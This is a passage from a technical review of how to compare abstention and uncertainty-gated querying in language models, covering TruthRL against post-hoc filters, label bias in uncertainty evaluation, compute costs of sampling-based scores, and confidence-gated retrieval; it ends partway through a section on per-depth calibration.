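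On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL answered 76.0% of questions and got 19.4% of all questions wrong. A second version, trained with a reward that treats an abstention as a wrong answer, answered almost everything, with 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. It scored far lower on accuracy minus hallucination rate. A filter that withheld some of the second model's answers could bring it down to answering 76.0% of questions, and it would match TruthRL if about 84% of the withheld answers were wrong. None of the methods in the paper's comparison includes such a filter.

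### Matching a single operating point

Zhang and colleagues make the missing comparison between a trained model and a selective-answering system when both answer the same number of questions. If the trained model answers *k* of *N* questions, they accept the selective-answering system's *k* most confident answers, breaking ties at random, and compare the two error rates.

The experiments used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model Qwen3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models had no access to documents. Each of the nine combinations of model and dataset had its own training run, and TruthRL's coverage ranged from about 20% to 90%.

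They dropped any question on which one of the compared methods produced malformed output. Most of these failures came from the models before training, so counting them as errors would have made selective answering look worse. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* instead keeps format errors in the total when pooling results.

Zhang and colleagues could not retrain TruthRL to a chosen coverage by changing the reward for abstaining, though this would have been the simpler method. When they changed the reward from −0.5 to 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, it rose by 7 points as abstaining became more rewarding, the opposite of the intended effect. In a wider test with Qwen2.5, coverage stayed near 100% at a reward of −1, where abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer. It dropped abruptly at −0.9 and then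 changed little.

The way TruthRL scales its rewards may be part of the reason. For each question, it subtracts the mean reward of the group of attempts from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five with three wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets +1.22 and each wrong answer −0.82, whether the abstention originally earned −0.9 or 0.5, because the division removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

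Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that when a model has almost stopped answering, the same scaling turns any penalty for errors into an effective penalty of 1. They also explain how a model can reach that state, using a simplified model in which many questions share one adjustable tendency to answer. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers that tendency for all questions, including those the model can solve. A second term in the objective is meant to keep the model close to its original behavior, but its effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare.

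Coverage does not always get stuck in this way. Wei and colleagues tried the same three abstention rewards on CRAG and obtained abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, in the intended order. But each rate required a separate training run, while a filter needs only a new threshold.

### Splitting the risk in two

To separate the effect of better answers from that of better-placed abstentions, Zhang and colleagues track what happens to each answer of the starting model. Let *r*₀ be its error rate on all *N* questions and *c* the coverage of the new system. Let *W* be the number of abstentions on questions that the starting model got wrong. Among the questions still answered, let *F* be the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled. The errors that remain are *r*₀*N* − *W* − *F*, and dividing by the *cN* answers gives

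risk = *r*₀/*c* − *F*/(*cN*) − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *W*/((1 − *c*)*N*).

They call *F*/(*cN*) *answering ability*. *Distinguishing ability* is *W*/((1 − *c*)*N*), the share of abstentions that fall on the starting model's errors. Two systems with the same starting model and coverage have the same first term and the same weight on distinguishing ability. A filter doesn't change the answers, so its answering ability is zero.

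Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA is an example. The filter here uses *semantic entropy*. The model answers the question ten more times, and the score is high if the answers spread over many different meanings. The counts below are per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published percentages. The starting model gets 398 wrong, and both systems decline 273.

| System | Starting errors declined | Net errors corrected | Errors left among 727 answers | Selective risk |
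|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-entropy filter | 237 | 0 | 161 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 235 | 45 | 118 | 16.2% |

TruthRL declined two fewer of the starting errors than the filter did, and its whole advantage comes from the 45 corrections. Averages over the nine settings show a similar pattern. The random row below is calculated from the published risks, since the expected distinguishing ability of random abstention is *r*₀.

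| System | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random abstention (expected) | 54.9% | 0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 59.47% | 0 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL seems much better than log-probability at choosing when to abstain, but log-probability is a weak baseline. Compared with the random row, it is less than 5 points better on average, and slightly worse on PopQA with both Qwen models. The score averages over only the words of the final answer, which the model writes after its reasoning. By then the model has probably settled on an answer and gives it high probability whether or not it is correct.

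Zhang and colleagues conclude that TruthRL's advantage over a strong filter lies in better answers, and its answering ability was positive in all nine settings. But a small difference in distinguishing ability can have a large effect on risk when coverage is low, because it is weighted by (1 − *c*)/*c*. One point of distinguishing ability changes the risk by about 0.1 points at 90% coverage and by 4 points at 20% coverage. With Qwen3 on PopQA, where coverage is 20%, TruthRL's distinguishing ability was 88.96% and the semantic-entropy filter's was 90.00%. That difference outweighed TruthRL's better answers, so its risk was higher than the filter's (31.45% against 28.48%).

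### Abstentions judged by another model's answers

The formula is exact, but it scores every abstention by whether the *starting* model was wrong. A filter withholds the starting model's answer, whereas TruthRL changes the model, and no one knows what the trained model would have answered on the questions it declined.

Suppose a starting model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and training fixes 60 of those errors without causing new ones. The trained model declines 200 questions: the 140 it would still get wrong and 60 it would get right. It makes no errors on the other 800, so no choice of abstentions could have given a lower risk. If the starting model also got those 60 declined questions right, the split gives a distinguishing ability of 140/200 = 70% and an answering ability of 60/800 = 7.5%. If those 60 are instead the questions that training fixed, the split gives 100% and 0%.

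In both cases the trained model withholds all of its own errors. The split can therefore make a model look worse at abstaining because its answers have improved. It can also make a model look better at abstaining than it is, by giving credit for declining a question that the starting model got wrong but the trained model has learned to answer.

The results for TruthRL and semantic entropy are so close that such effects could change the comparison. In the TriviaQA example, the gap in distinguishing ability is 0.6 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 273 abstentions. If the trained model would have correctly answered just ten of the questions that it declined and the starting model got wrong, its success rate measured by its own errors would be 3.7 points lower. TruthRL's prompt also included "I don't know" as an option, while the starting model's did not, so some of the change in answers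 may come from the prompt.

On average, TruthRL was about as precise as semantic entropy at declining questions the starting model got wrong, and it got more of the questions it still answered right. These results do not establish that TruthRL abstains no better than a filter. Measuring how well it recognizes its own errors would require its answers to the questions it declined. Blocking "I don't know" during generation might produce those answers, but they might differ from the ones the model would have given freely.

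### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If TruthRL leads because its answers are better, then adding a filter to a model that answers equally well should close the gap. Zhang and colleagues test this with *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select* (TAPS). They first train the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, as Wei and colleagues did for their accuracy-only version. They then filter its answers using semantic entropy or a *probe*, a logistic regression that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. They fit the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, and fit it again after the accuracy training.

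They compare TAPS with TruthRL and two other trained methods. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to follow each answer with a statement that it is sure or unsure, and *UCPO* (2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. Each row below gives the selective risk in percent, averaged over the nine settings, at the coverages of that row's trained method. Coverage differs between rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

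| Trained method | Its risk | Starting model, entropy filter | Starting model, probe | TAPS, entropy filter | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

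R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a filter on the untrained model. TruthRL was more competitive, but TAPS with the probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.49 points lower on average across all 27. TAPS won all nine comparisons on Qwen3, by an average of 5.05 points. Its ten losses were all on Qwen2.5 and Llama, where its risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's on average. With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, it lost to all three versions of TruthRL, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

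The 17 wins in 27 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same nine TAPS models appear in all three TruthRL rows at nearly the same coverages. The results are a clear win on one reasoning model and roughly a tie on the two others. A tie is still useful to a developer who wants to adjust coverage after training.

With the probe as the filter, accuracy training helped in all 45 comparisons with the starting model. With semantic entropy as the filter, it raised the risk in 9 of 45. The worst case was Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions at UCPO's coverage of 14.7%, where the risk rose from 19.84% to 36.90%, above UCPO's 27.38%. Ties may partly explain this increase. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten extra answers agree, and accuracy training may make the model more consistent even when it is wrong. If the unanimous answers cover much more than 14.7% of the questions,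 the filter selects among them at random.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the answers of the Qwen3 model trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold more of them. This can only lower coverage, because the model gives no answers to the questions it declined. On TriviaQA, the resulting curve largely overlapped with TAPS's. On the other two data sets, it was competitive with TAPS and sometimes better at low coverage, but worse close to TruthRL's original coverage. TruthRL's single operating point was worse than TAPS in every Qwen3 comparison, so some of that deficit comes from the trained decision to abstain and disappears when a probe withholds more answers.

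### When the correctness labels are biased

All of these comparisons depend on a person, or more often a program, judging which answers are correct. An image classifier's prediction can be checked against a label, but a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) studies how errors in judging correctness affect the ranking of uncertainty estimators by AUROC.

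Random mistakes are fairly harmless. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, true values of 0.85 and 0.75 become 0.78 and 0.70. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same.

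The order of the estimators can change if the label and the score both depend on something else, such as length. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 wrong, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so as an uncertainty score it has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling program marks the 25 long right answers as wrong. The 25 answers it labels right are all short, while 50 of the 75 it labels wrong are long, so the measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83. For an estimator whose scores are unrelated to length, the measured AUROC falls from a true value of 0.75 to 0.67, which places it well below length.

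Common methods have both biases. A standard confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the words in an answer, so longer answers tend to look less certain. ROUGE-L, a widely used measure of word overlap with a reference answer, penalizes extra words in its usual form. Santilli and colleagues tested eight estimators with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the estimators changed with the labels. Counting words or characters did well when labels came from measures of text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's judgments also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers.

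*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found large effects. The measured performance of perplexity, a score based on average word probability, fell by up to 45.9% when a language-model judge replaced ROUGE. However, Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps to compute the uncertainty score, errors in the judgments and the score can coincide.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the most obvious problems. They ask for short answers, show the judge only the final answer without the reasoning, and use different judges for training and testing. They also compared the test judge with human labels on 300 outputs, 100 each from the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL. The judge agreed with the humans on 91% of them. It rejected 25 answers that the humans had marked as right and accepted only one that they had not, so it tends to overstate risk.

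The rejections were spread evenly, with 8 or 9 in each group of 100. But with samples of this size, the true rates could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and TAPS leads TruthRL by only 1.5 points on average. A judge slightly harsher on one method's answers could erase or double that lead. The check also doesn't show whether the rejected answers had low confidence scores. For instance, a right answer that uses an unusual name might not match the reference and might also be rare among the ten extra answers, which would make semantic entropy look better at finding errors than it is.

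## Uncertainty scores that need extra model calls

The semantic-entropy filter and TruthRL declined the same number of questions, but the filter needed ten extra answers to every question, while TruthRL needed none. Matching the query rate equalises how often systems ask for outside help, but it does not limit the computation they use to decide whether to ask.

"Query budget" can mean a limit on requests to an outside source or on calls to the model itself. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, re-examines an earlier study that capped each reasoning method at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, where a query is a call to the model under test. Below, a *query* is still a request to an outside source, and an *extra generation* is an additional output from the agent's own model that an estimator needs for its score. The agent makes queries only on the inputs the gate selects, but it usually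 needs extra generations on every input, because the gate can't act without a score.

### How the scores are computed

*Single-pass scores* use the probabilities a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) while it writes its answer. Sequence probability is the negative logarithm of the product of these probabilities. Mean token entropy averages how widely the model spread its probability at each position in the answer. Neither score needs an extra generation, but both need access to the probabilities.

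A *consistency score* measures how much a model's other possible answers differ from the one it gave. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*. After the model writes its answer, it generates *M* more, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A smaller model rates each sample's similarity *s* to the original answer from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of 1 − *s*. This takes *M* extra generations and *M* comparisons.

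Semantic entropy also starts from *M* samples, but groups them by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*, the score is

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

According to *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the standard version computes the shares from the model's probabilities, and a discrete version counts samples. The comparisons also add up. The paper's own score checks whether each sample implies each of the others, which takes 90 checks for ten samples.

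Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the consistency score is 0.4 when the answer being scored is Canberra and 0.7 when it is Sydney. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it describes the question rather than the particular answer. Discrete semantic entropy also produces ties, because ten samples can divide into groups with only 42 different size patterns, which limits it to at most 42 values. With two samples, it takes only two values.

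### A worked example with costs

Suppose that an answer costs 1 unit, ten extra samples cost 10 and an expert query costs 20. The average cost per question is then

cost = answer + extra generations + query rate × 20.

At a 20% query rate, a single-pass system uses 1 + 4 = 5 units per question and a sampling system uses 1 + 10 + 4 = 15. With 15 units per question, the single-pass system could query 70% of questions.

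This example shows the effect on accuracy using estimators A and B from the opening section. It assumes that A uses ten samples, B uses a single pass, and the expert is always correct. The rows for B at 32% and 70% also assume that its errors are spread evenly between the rates already given and beyond them.

| Gate | Query rate (share of questions) | Units per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
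| A (ten samples) | 20% | 15 | 92% |
| B (single-pass) | 20% | 5 | 89% |
| B (single-pass) | 32% | 7.4 | 92% |
| Random | 60% | 13 | 92% |
| B (single-pass) | 70% | 15 | 97% |

A is the better estimator at equal query rates, but B reaches the same accuracy for about half the cost. Even random querying reaches 92% for less than A does. Per 100 questions, A would need 12 fewer queries than B, but its samples would cost an extra 1,000 units, so A would be cheaper than B only if a query costs more than about 83 units.

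The system could make fewer extra calls by sampling only on questions where a score that takes little compute indicates some doubt. If it sampled on 40% of questions and still queried 20%, it would use 9 units. It would miss any error where that score indicated high confidence, so the rule for when to sample would need its own test.

### What extra generations add

Fadeeva and colleagues compare scores by the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). The PRR is the area between a score's rejection curve and that of random rejection, divided by the same area for an oracle that rejects the worst answers first. Random rejection therefore gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. All scores are evaluated at the same rejection rates, but some can require more extra generations than others.

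They tested three small language models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on six sets of questions with short answers. These are averages over the six versions, calculated from the published results:

| Score | Extra generations | Mean PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.35 |
| Mean token entropy | 0 | 0.38 |
| Consistency, random samples | 10 | 0.42 |
| Consistency, beam search | 10 | 0.45 |

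Semantic entropy beat mean token entropy on only two of the six versions, by 0.012 and 0.002, so its ten generations added almost nothing here. Fadeeva and colleagues say its results were weak mainly because it scores the question instead of the answer. Consistency scores did better on average, but on the instruction-tuned Gemma model the better one reached only 0.252, compared with 0.317 for mean token entropy.

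The last two rows use the same number of candidates but generate them differently. Random sampling often repeats short answers. On one set of trivia questions, 30–50% of the samples for answers of two to four tokens were duplicates. Beam search keeps the *M* most probable partial answers at each step, which guarantees that the final candidates differ. The consistency score then weights each candidate by its probability. Beam search improved this score on all six versions, although by only 0.001 on one. On the two datasets broken down by answer length, the gain became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more.

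A drawback of beam search is that it ignores every answer outside the beam. Let *m* be the probability that the model gives one of the *M* candidates in the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the beam estimate has the smaller expected squared error whenever *m* exceeds 1 − 1/(2√*M*), which is 0.842 for ten candidates. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked met this condition. Beam search can still be more accurate on the others, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The experiments are better evidence for beam search than the proof is.

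Comparing methods at ten candidates each also understates beam search's advantage, because its PRR levelled off at about five candidates on trivia questions and two on multiple-choice questions. Fadeeva and colleagues say the estimate adds essentially no computation when a system already uses beam search to write its answers. In the main experiments, however, the answers came from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. A system built that way would have to run beam search separately.

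The intermediate output from a single generation can sometimes replace the extra samples. *Diffusion language models* start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over several steps, which produces a series of drafts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called D-CoCoA-L that uses these drafts. The score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, each taken at the step when the model fixed it, multiplied by a measure of how much the drafts differ from the final text. A small model compares the drafts with the final text, and the diffusion model generates nothing extra.

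They compared it with two sampling methods: KLE, which computes an entropy from the similarities among samples, and CoCoA-MCNLL, which combines disagreement among samples with an estimate of the answer's likelihood. The results below are for LLaDA-1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters. PRR is averaged over eight datasets and covers rejection rates up to 50%. The last two columns give the extra computation per trivia question and per school mathematics question, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

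| Score | Mean PRR | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities alone | 0.33 | about 0 | about 0 |
| D-CoCoA-L | 0.35 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| KLE | 0.36 | 95 | 1,870 |
| CoCoA-MCNLL | 0.38 | 153 | 2,112 |

KLE's mean PRR was 0.01 higher than D-CoCoA-L's, but KLE used more than 450 times as much extra computation on both tasks. The compute figures come from only ten questions per task, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. Running times differed by a factor of roughly one hundred. KLE had a higher PRR than D-CoCoA-L on trivia (0.60 against 0.53) and a lower one on mathematics (0.17 against 0.23), where token probabilities alone reached 0.30.

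A few samples may provide most of the remaining benefit. When Vazhentsev and colleagues added one sampled answer to D-CoCoA-L, its mean PRR rose from 0.35 to 0.37. With two samples it reached 0.38, the same as CoCoA-MCNLL, and with ten it was still 0.38. Reporting quality at several sample counts is therefore more informative than using ten samples for every method.

### When the samples also vote on the answer

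The extra generations used to estimate uncertainty can also improve the answer if the system takes a majority vote over them. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) uses disagreement among samples to decide which questions should get more samples. The system has no outside source, so its budget consists only of its own generations.

The method first draws two probe samples for every question. It stops sampling the questions on which the probes agree and divides the rest of the budget evenly among the others. With four questions and a budget of 16 samples, the probes use eight. If the probes agree on two questions, the other two get four more samples each, for a total of six each.

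Nguyen counts the probes toward the total and includes them in the final vote. If the count left out the probes, a nominal average of four samples per question would actually be six. If the count included them but the vote did not, some of the counted samples would not contribute to the answer. Nguyen tests the second case on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With an average of four samples per question, uniform allocation had a mean accuracy of 45.0% over five benchmarks. The new allocation reached 46.0% when it discarded the probes and 47.0% when it reused them. On this model, half of the gain came from better allocation and half from keeping the probes in the vote.

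Across five models, the full method averaged about 2.3 points more than uniform allocation at this budget. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. At 16 samples per question, none of the tested settings showed a significant gain, and two showed significant losses for Qwen2.5-7B. The allocation rule is designed to maximize the chance that a correct answer appears at least once, and more samples raise that chance. But a majority vote improves only if the correct answer is also the most common one. If there are two possible answers and each sample has a 40% chance of being right, taking more samples eventually makes the vote less accurate.

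Adaptive-Consistency stops sampling a question once its votes look decisive, so it has no setting for the total number of samples. Nguyen tuned its stopping threshold for each model and dataset until the average was as close as possible to the target. Adaptive-Consistency came second to the new method on the three smaller models, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, and beat it slightly on the two larger ones. Another rival, which first prompts the model to label each question easy or hard, got the same number of samples plus one short extra call per question. The sample count leaves out this call, though a token count would include it. Nguyen also checked that the fixed-budget methods used similar numbers of tokens per sample. Without that check, a method that sends more samples to hard questions might gain from longer responses.

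### Labels as a third budget

Other estimators are fitted to labelled examples instead of using extra generations. The probe in the TAPS experiments was one of these. In the tests on LLaDA-1.5, the best fitted score reached a mean PRR of 0.37 with no sampling, between KLE and CoCoA-MCNLL. It was fitted to 1,000 labelled examples per task, or 500 for two of the tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound for fitted scores, because the labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test questions and fitted scores often do much worse on unfamiliar material.

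Developers may already have these labels. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers rarely deploy a model without first evaluating it on labelled data, and it uses such data to train a classifier that predicts whether a response is correct. However, labels used to fit an estimator can't also test it independently. The same labels could also improve the use of zero-shot scores, which need no fitting, for example by helping to choose the best of several scores for a task. A comparison that gives the labels only to the fitted method therefore leaves the label budget unequal.

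More labels do not always produce a better gate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of labelled trajectories (complete records of a run) from language models that act over many steps. More labels improved calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed success rates, but not the ranking of successes above failures.

Experiments by Lin and colleagues on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, show why. At each step, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers then used labelled runs to fit a curve that converts the stated chance into an observed success rate. Like other monotone rescalings, the curve can create ties but otherwise keeps the scores in the same order. For Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the calibration error from 0.209 to 0.008 but barely changed AUROC, from 0.533 to 0.549. For Llama-3.1-8B,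 the calibration error fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only because the fitted curve had become flat. It predicted the average success rate at every step, so the scores were well calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask for help.

The original Llama score had an AUROC of 0.293, so higher stated confidence tended to accompany failure. Someone with labels could have detected this and reversed the score, which would have raised the AUROC to 0.707.

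Simple counts are a useful baseline for methods that rely on labels or extra generations. A model fitted to the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, because failed runs tended to last longer. It also used labelled runs, but needed no confidence statement from the agent. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports the number of turns and tool calls as baselines that need no extra model calls. The total length of a run can help decide whether to accept its result, but Lin and colleagues warn that this length isn't available to a monitor during the run.

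### Equal queries or equal total cost

Equal query rates are the right basis for comparison when outside help is scarcer than computation. If a radiologist can review only 50 scans a day, saving computation does not raise that limit, and the hospital may be willing to run ten extra generations to choose better scans for review. Equal query rates also work for finding out which score ranks errors best, regardless of how much computation it needs.

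Equal total cost is the better basis for comparison when the same money or computing time could be spent on either samples or queries, as is often true when the expert is a larger model. Suppose each call to the small model costs 1 unit and each call to the large model costs 5. Calling both models on every question costs 6 units per question, while answering once with the small model and drawing ten more samples from it costs 11 before any query. A gate that relies on sampling may therefore outperform other gates at every query rate and still cost more than querying the large model on every question.

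Mirzaei shows how to make such a comparison fairly, using reasoning methods such as self-criticism and debate. Mirzaei compares each method with a majority vote over repeated answers, matching the number of tokens the method actually generated instead of setting one limit for all methods. Mirzaei generates 16 answers per question once and draws subsets of different sizes, which gives a curve of accuracy against token count without generating new answers for each point. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and ten were reliably worse.

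For a gate, the corresponding baseline is a single-pass score with its threshold adjusted until its total compute matches the gate's. In the worked example, this baseline reaches 97% at 15 units, while the sampling gate reaches 92%. To compare two gates that both use samples, one can instead compute both scores from the same stored samples. Mirzaei did something similar with eight answers per question, comparing the model's own choice among them with a majority vote. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vote was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. Differences in sampling could not explain the gap, because both methods used the same answers.

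Measuring how much compute a method uses can also reveal that a conditional step never runs. Reflexion, one of the methods in the study, retries a question only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged its answers right every time, so Reflexion never retried and used about as much compute as a single answer. Its accuracy looked good for the compute it used, but the experiment had not tested reflection.

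## Retrieval agents compared by replaying stored states

In the tests so far, each input called for one decision, whether to answer or query. An agent that searches for documents decides several times on the same question, because each retrieval adds new text and often changes its answer and confidence. Two gates run separately would soon reach different states, which is the closed-loop problem from the opening section. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, avoids this by collecting the documents, answers and confidences beforehand and running every gate over the same stored record. A query here is one retrieval, and the query rate is the mean number of retrievals per question.

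### How the replay works

The test questions, 1,852 from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, require facts from several passages. Each question comes with passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer and distractors that do not support it. Chhikara ranks the distractors by their similarity to the question, arranges supporting passages and distractors alternately in one list, and assigns the passages in turn to three slices, so that the first and fourth passages both go to slice one. Each retrieval reveals the next slice, and earlier slices stay visible.

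Three models (Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) then answer every question four times, once with no passages (depth 0) and once each with one, two and three slices (depths 1 to 3). Each time, the model also states how likely its answer is to be right. Another language model judges the answers. After that, comparing gates requires no further model calls.

Both gates use the same rule. If the confidence is at least 0.7, the agent commits to its current answer. Otherwise it retrieves, up to three times. An agent still below 0.7 after the third retrieval abstains if its confidence is 0.3 or less and otherwise escalates the question. The *raw* gate applies this rule to the model's stated confidence. The *calibrated* gate first adjusts the stated confidence using a map fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function that best matches stated confidence to the observed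 share of right answers. Chhikara fits one map per model, using only the depth-0 answers to 4,910 other questions.

Suppose the stated confidences on a question at depths 0 to 3 are 0.75, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and the map converts them to 0.50, 0.62, 0.72 and 0.72. The raw gate commits at depth 0, while the calibrated gate retrieves twice and commits at depth 2. Neither gate uses any state beyond the one where it stops.

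The prompt at each depth contains the question and the visible passages but no earlier answers or decisions. The state at depth 2 is therefore the same whichever gate is used, and the gate determines only when the agent stops. In this artificial setting, replay gives exactly the result that separate runs would.

### Equal thresholds, unequal rates

The table gives results in percent, except for the number of retrievals. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies at each depth, shows the best overall accuracy achievable by choosing each question's depth at random, with the same mean number of retrievals, and always answering.

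| Data and model | Gate | Retrievals per question | Coverage | Accuracy when committed | Overall accuracy | Random depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral | Raw | 0.07 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| | Calibrated | 2.44 | 55.7 | 83.1 | 46.3 | 78.4 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS | Raw | 0.44 | 99.6 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 63.3 |
| | Calibrated | 1.43 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 | Raw | 0.42 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
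| | Calibrated | 1.40 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral | Raw | 0.26 | 99.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| | Calibrated | 2.92 | 7.3 | 45.5 | 3.3 | 54.1 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS | Raw | 1.16 | 91.4 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| | Calibrated | 2.59 | 36.0 | 80.3 | 28.9 | 57.9 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3 | Raw | 1.10 | 95.4 | 43.7 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| | Calibrated | 2.14 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 38.8 | 49.5 |

Calibration raised accuracy on committed answers in all six pairs, by 16 to 41 percentage points. Overall accuracy, which counts an unanswered question as wrong, rose on HotpotQA and fell on MuSiQue. The most lopsided case was Mistral on MuSiQue, where accuracy on committed answers rose from 15.9% to 45.5% while coverage fell from 99.7% to 7.3%. The raw gate committed to 603 answers after about 160 retrievals, and 96 were right. The calibrated gate committed to 44 answers after nearly 1,800 retrievals, and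 20 were right.

Both gates use a threshold of 0.7, but they differ in coverage and in retrievals per question. Chhikara states that the study does not match risk or coverage. The study tests what happens when a developer keeps a threshold but changes what the score means. That is a sensible question, but answering it does not show which score makes the better gate.

The last column gives a rough comparison at equal retrieval rates. The raw gate beats random depth in five of the six pairs, by up to 7.4 points, so stated confidence carries some information about when to retrieve. The calibrated gate beats random depth only once, but it leaves many questions unanswered while the random policy answers all of them, so this result does not show that calibration made the retrieval decisions worse. The stored answers are enough to separate the two effects by replaying the calibrated gate with a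 forced answer after the third retrieval.

For Mistral on MuSiQue, however, even the accuracy on committed answers is low for the amount of retrieval. Always retrieving three times and answering every question takes almost the same amount of retrieval and gives 54.9% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy of the 44 answers that the calibrated gate selected.

### Calibration with re-matched thresholds

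Let *v*\* be the lowest stated confidence that the map turns into 0.7 or more. The map never decreases, so a calibrated confidence reaches 0.7 exactly when the stated confidence reaches *v*\*. The calibrated gate at 0.7 therefore commits in the same states as the raw gate at *v*\* at every depth, so it makes the same retrievals and returns the same answers. In the example above, a raw threshold of 0.95 also produces two retrievals and a commitment at depth 2. Raising the raw gate's threshold would have produced every gain in the table, because the calibrated gate's results are a different operating point on the same curve.

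Ties are the one exception, and they limit the calibrated gate. Isotonic regression often produces flat stretches, so stated confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 might both become 0.60. The raw gate can commit at 0.95 and retrieve at 0.90, but the calibrated gate must do the same thing at both. If thresholds can be chosen freely, the raw gate can reach every operating point the calibrated gate can, and sometimes others.

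The argument holds only if the map acts on the final score, because a transformation applied before averaging can change which questions the gate selects. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) studies a gate that has the model draft 20 tokens without documents and retrieves once if the draft looks uncertain. One of its uncertainty scores takes the gap between the model's scores for the two most likely tokens at each position, applies a decreasing function to each gap, and averages the results. The main text treats thresholding this score as equivalent to thresholding the average gap, but the appendix proves it only for drafts whose gaps all shift by the same amount. With the default function, a two-token draft with gaps of 0 and 6 scores 0.57, and one with gaps of 2.5 and 2.5 scores 0.43. By this score the first draft is more uncertain, although its average gap is larger.

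The map must also be the same at every depth. A separate map for each depth would amount to four different raw thresholds, which no single raw threshold could reproduce. A gate with separate maps might really choose better states, and a comparison at equal retrieval rates and equal coverage could show whether it did.

A single map can make the threshold a probability of being right. A developer who wants the agent to answer only when that probability is at least 70% can set the threshold to 0.7 without searching for *v*\*. This is useful as long as the map stays correct.

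### A map that fails after three retrievals

Chhikara checked the maps at each depth using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten confidence bands. Each cell shows the error in percentage points before and after calibration.

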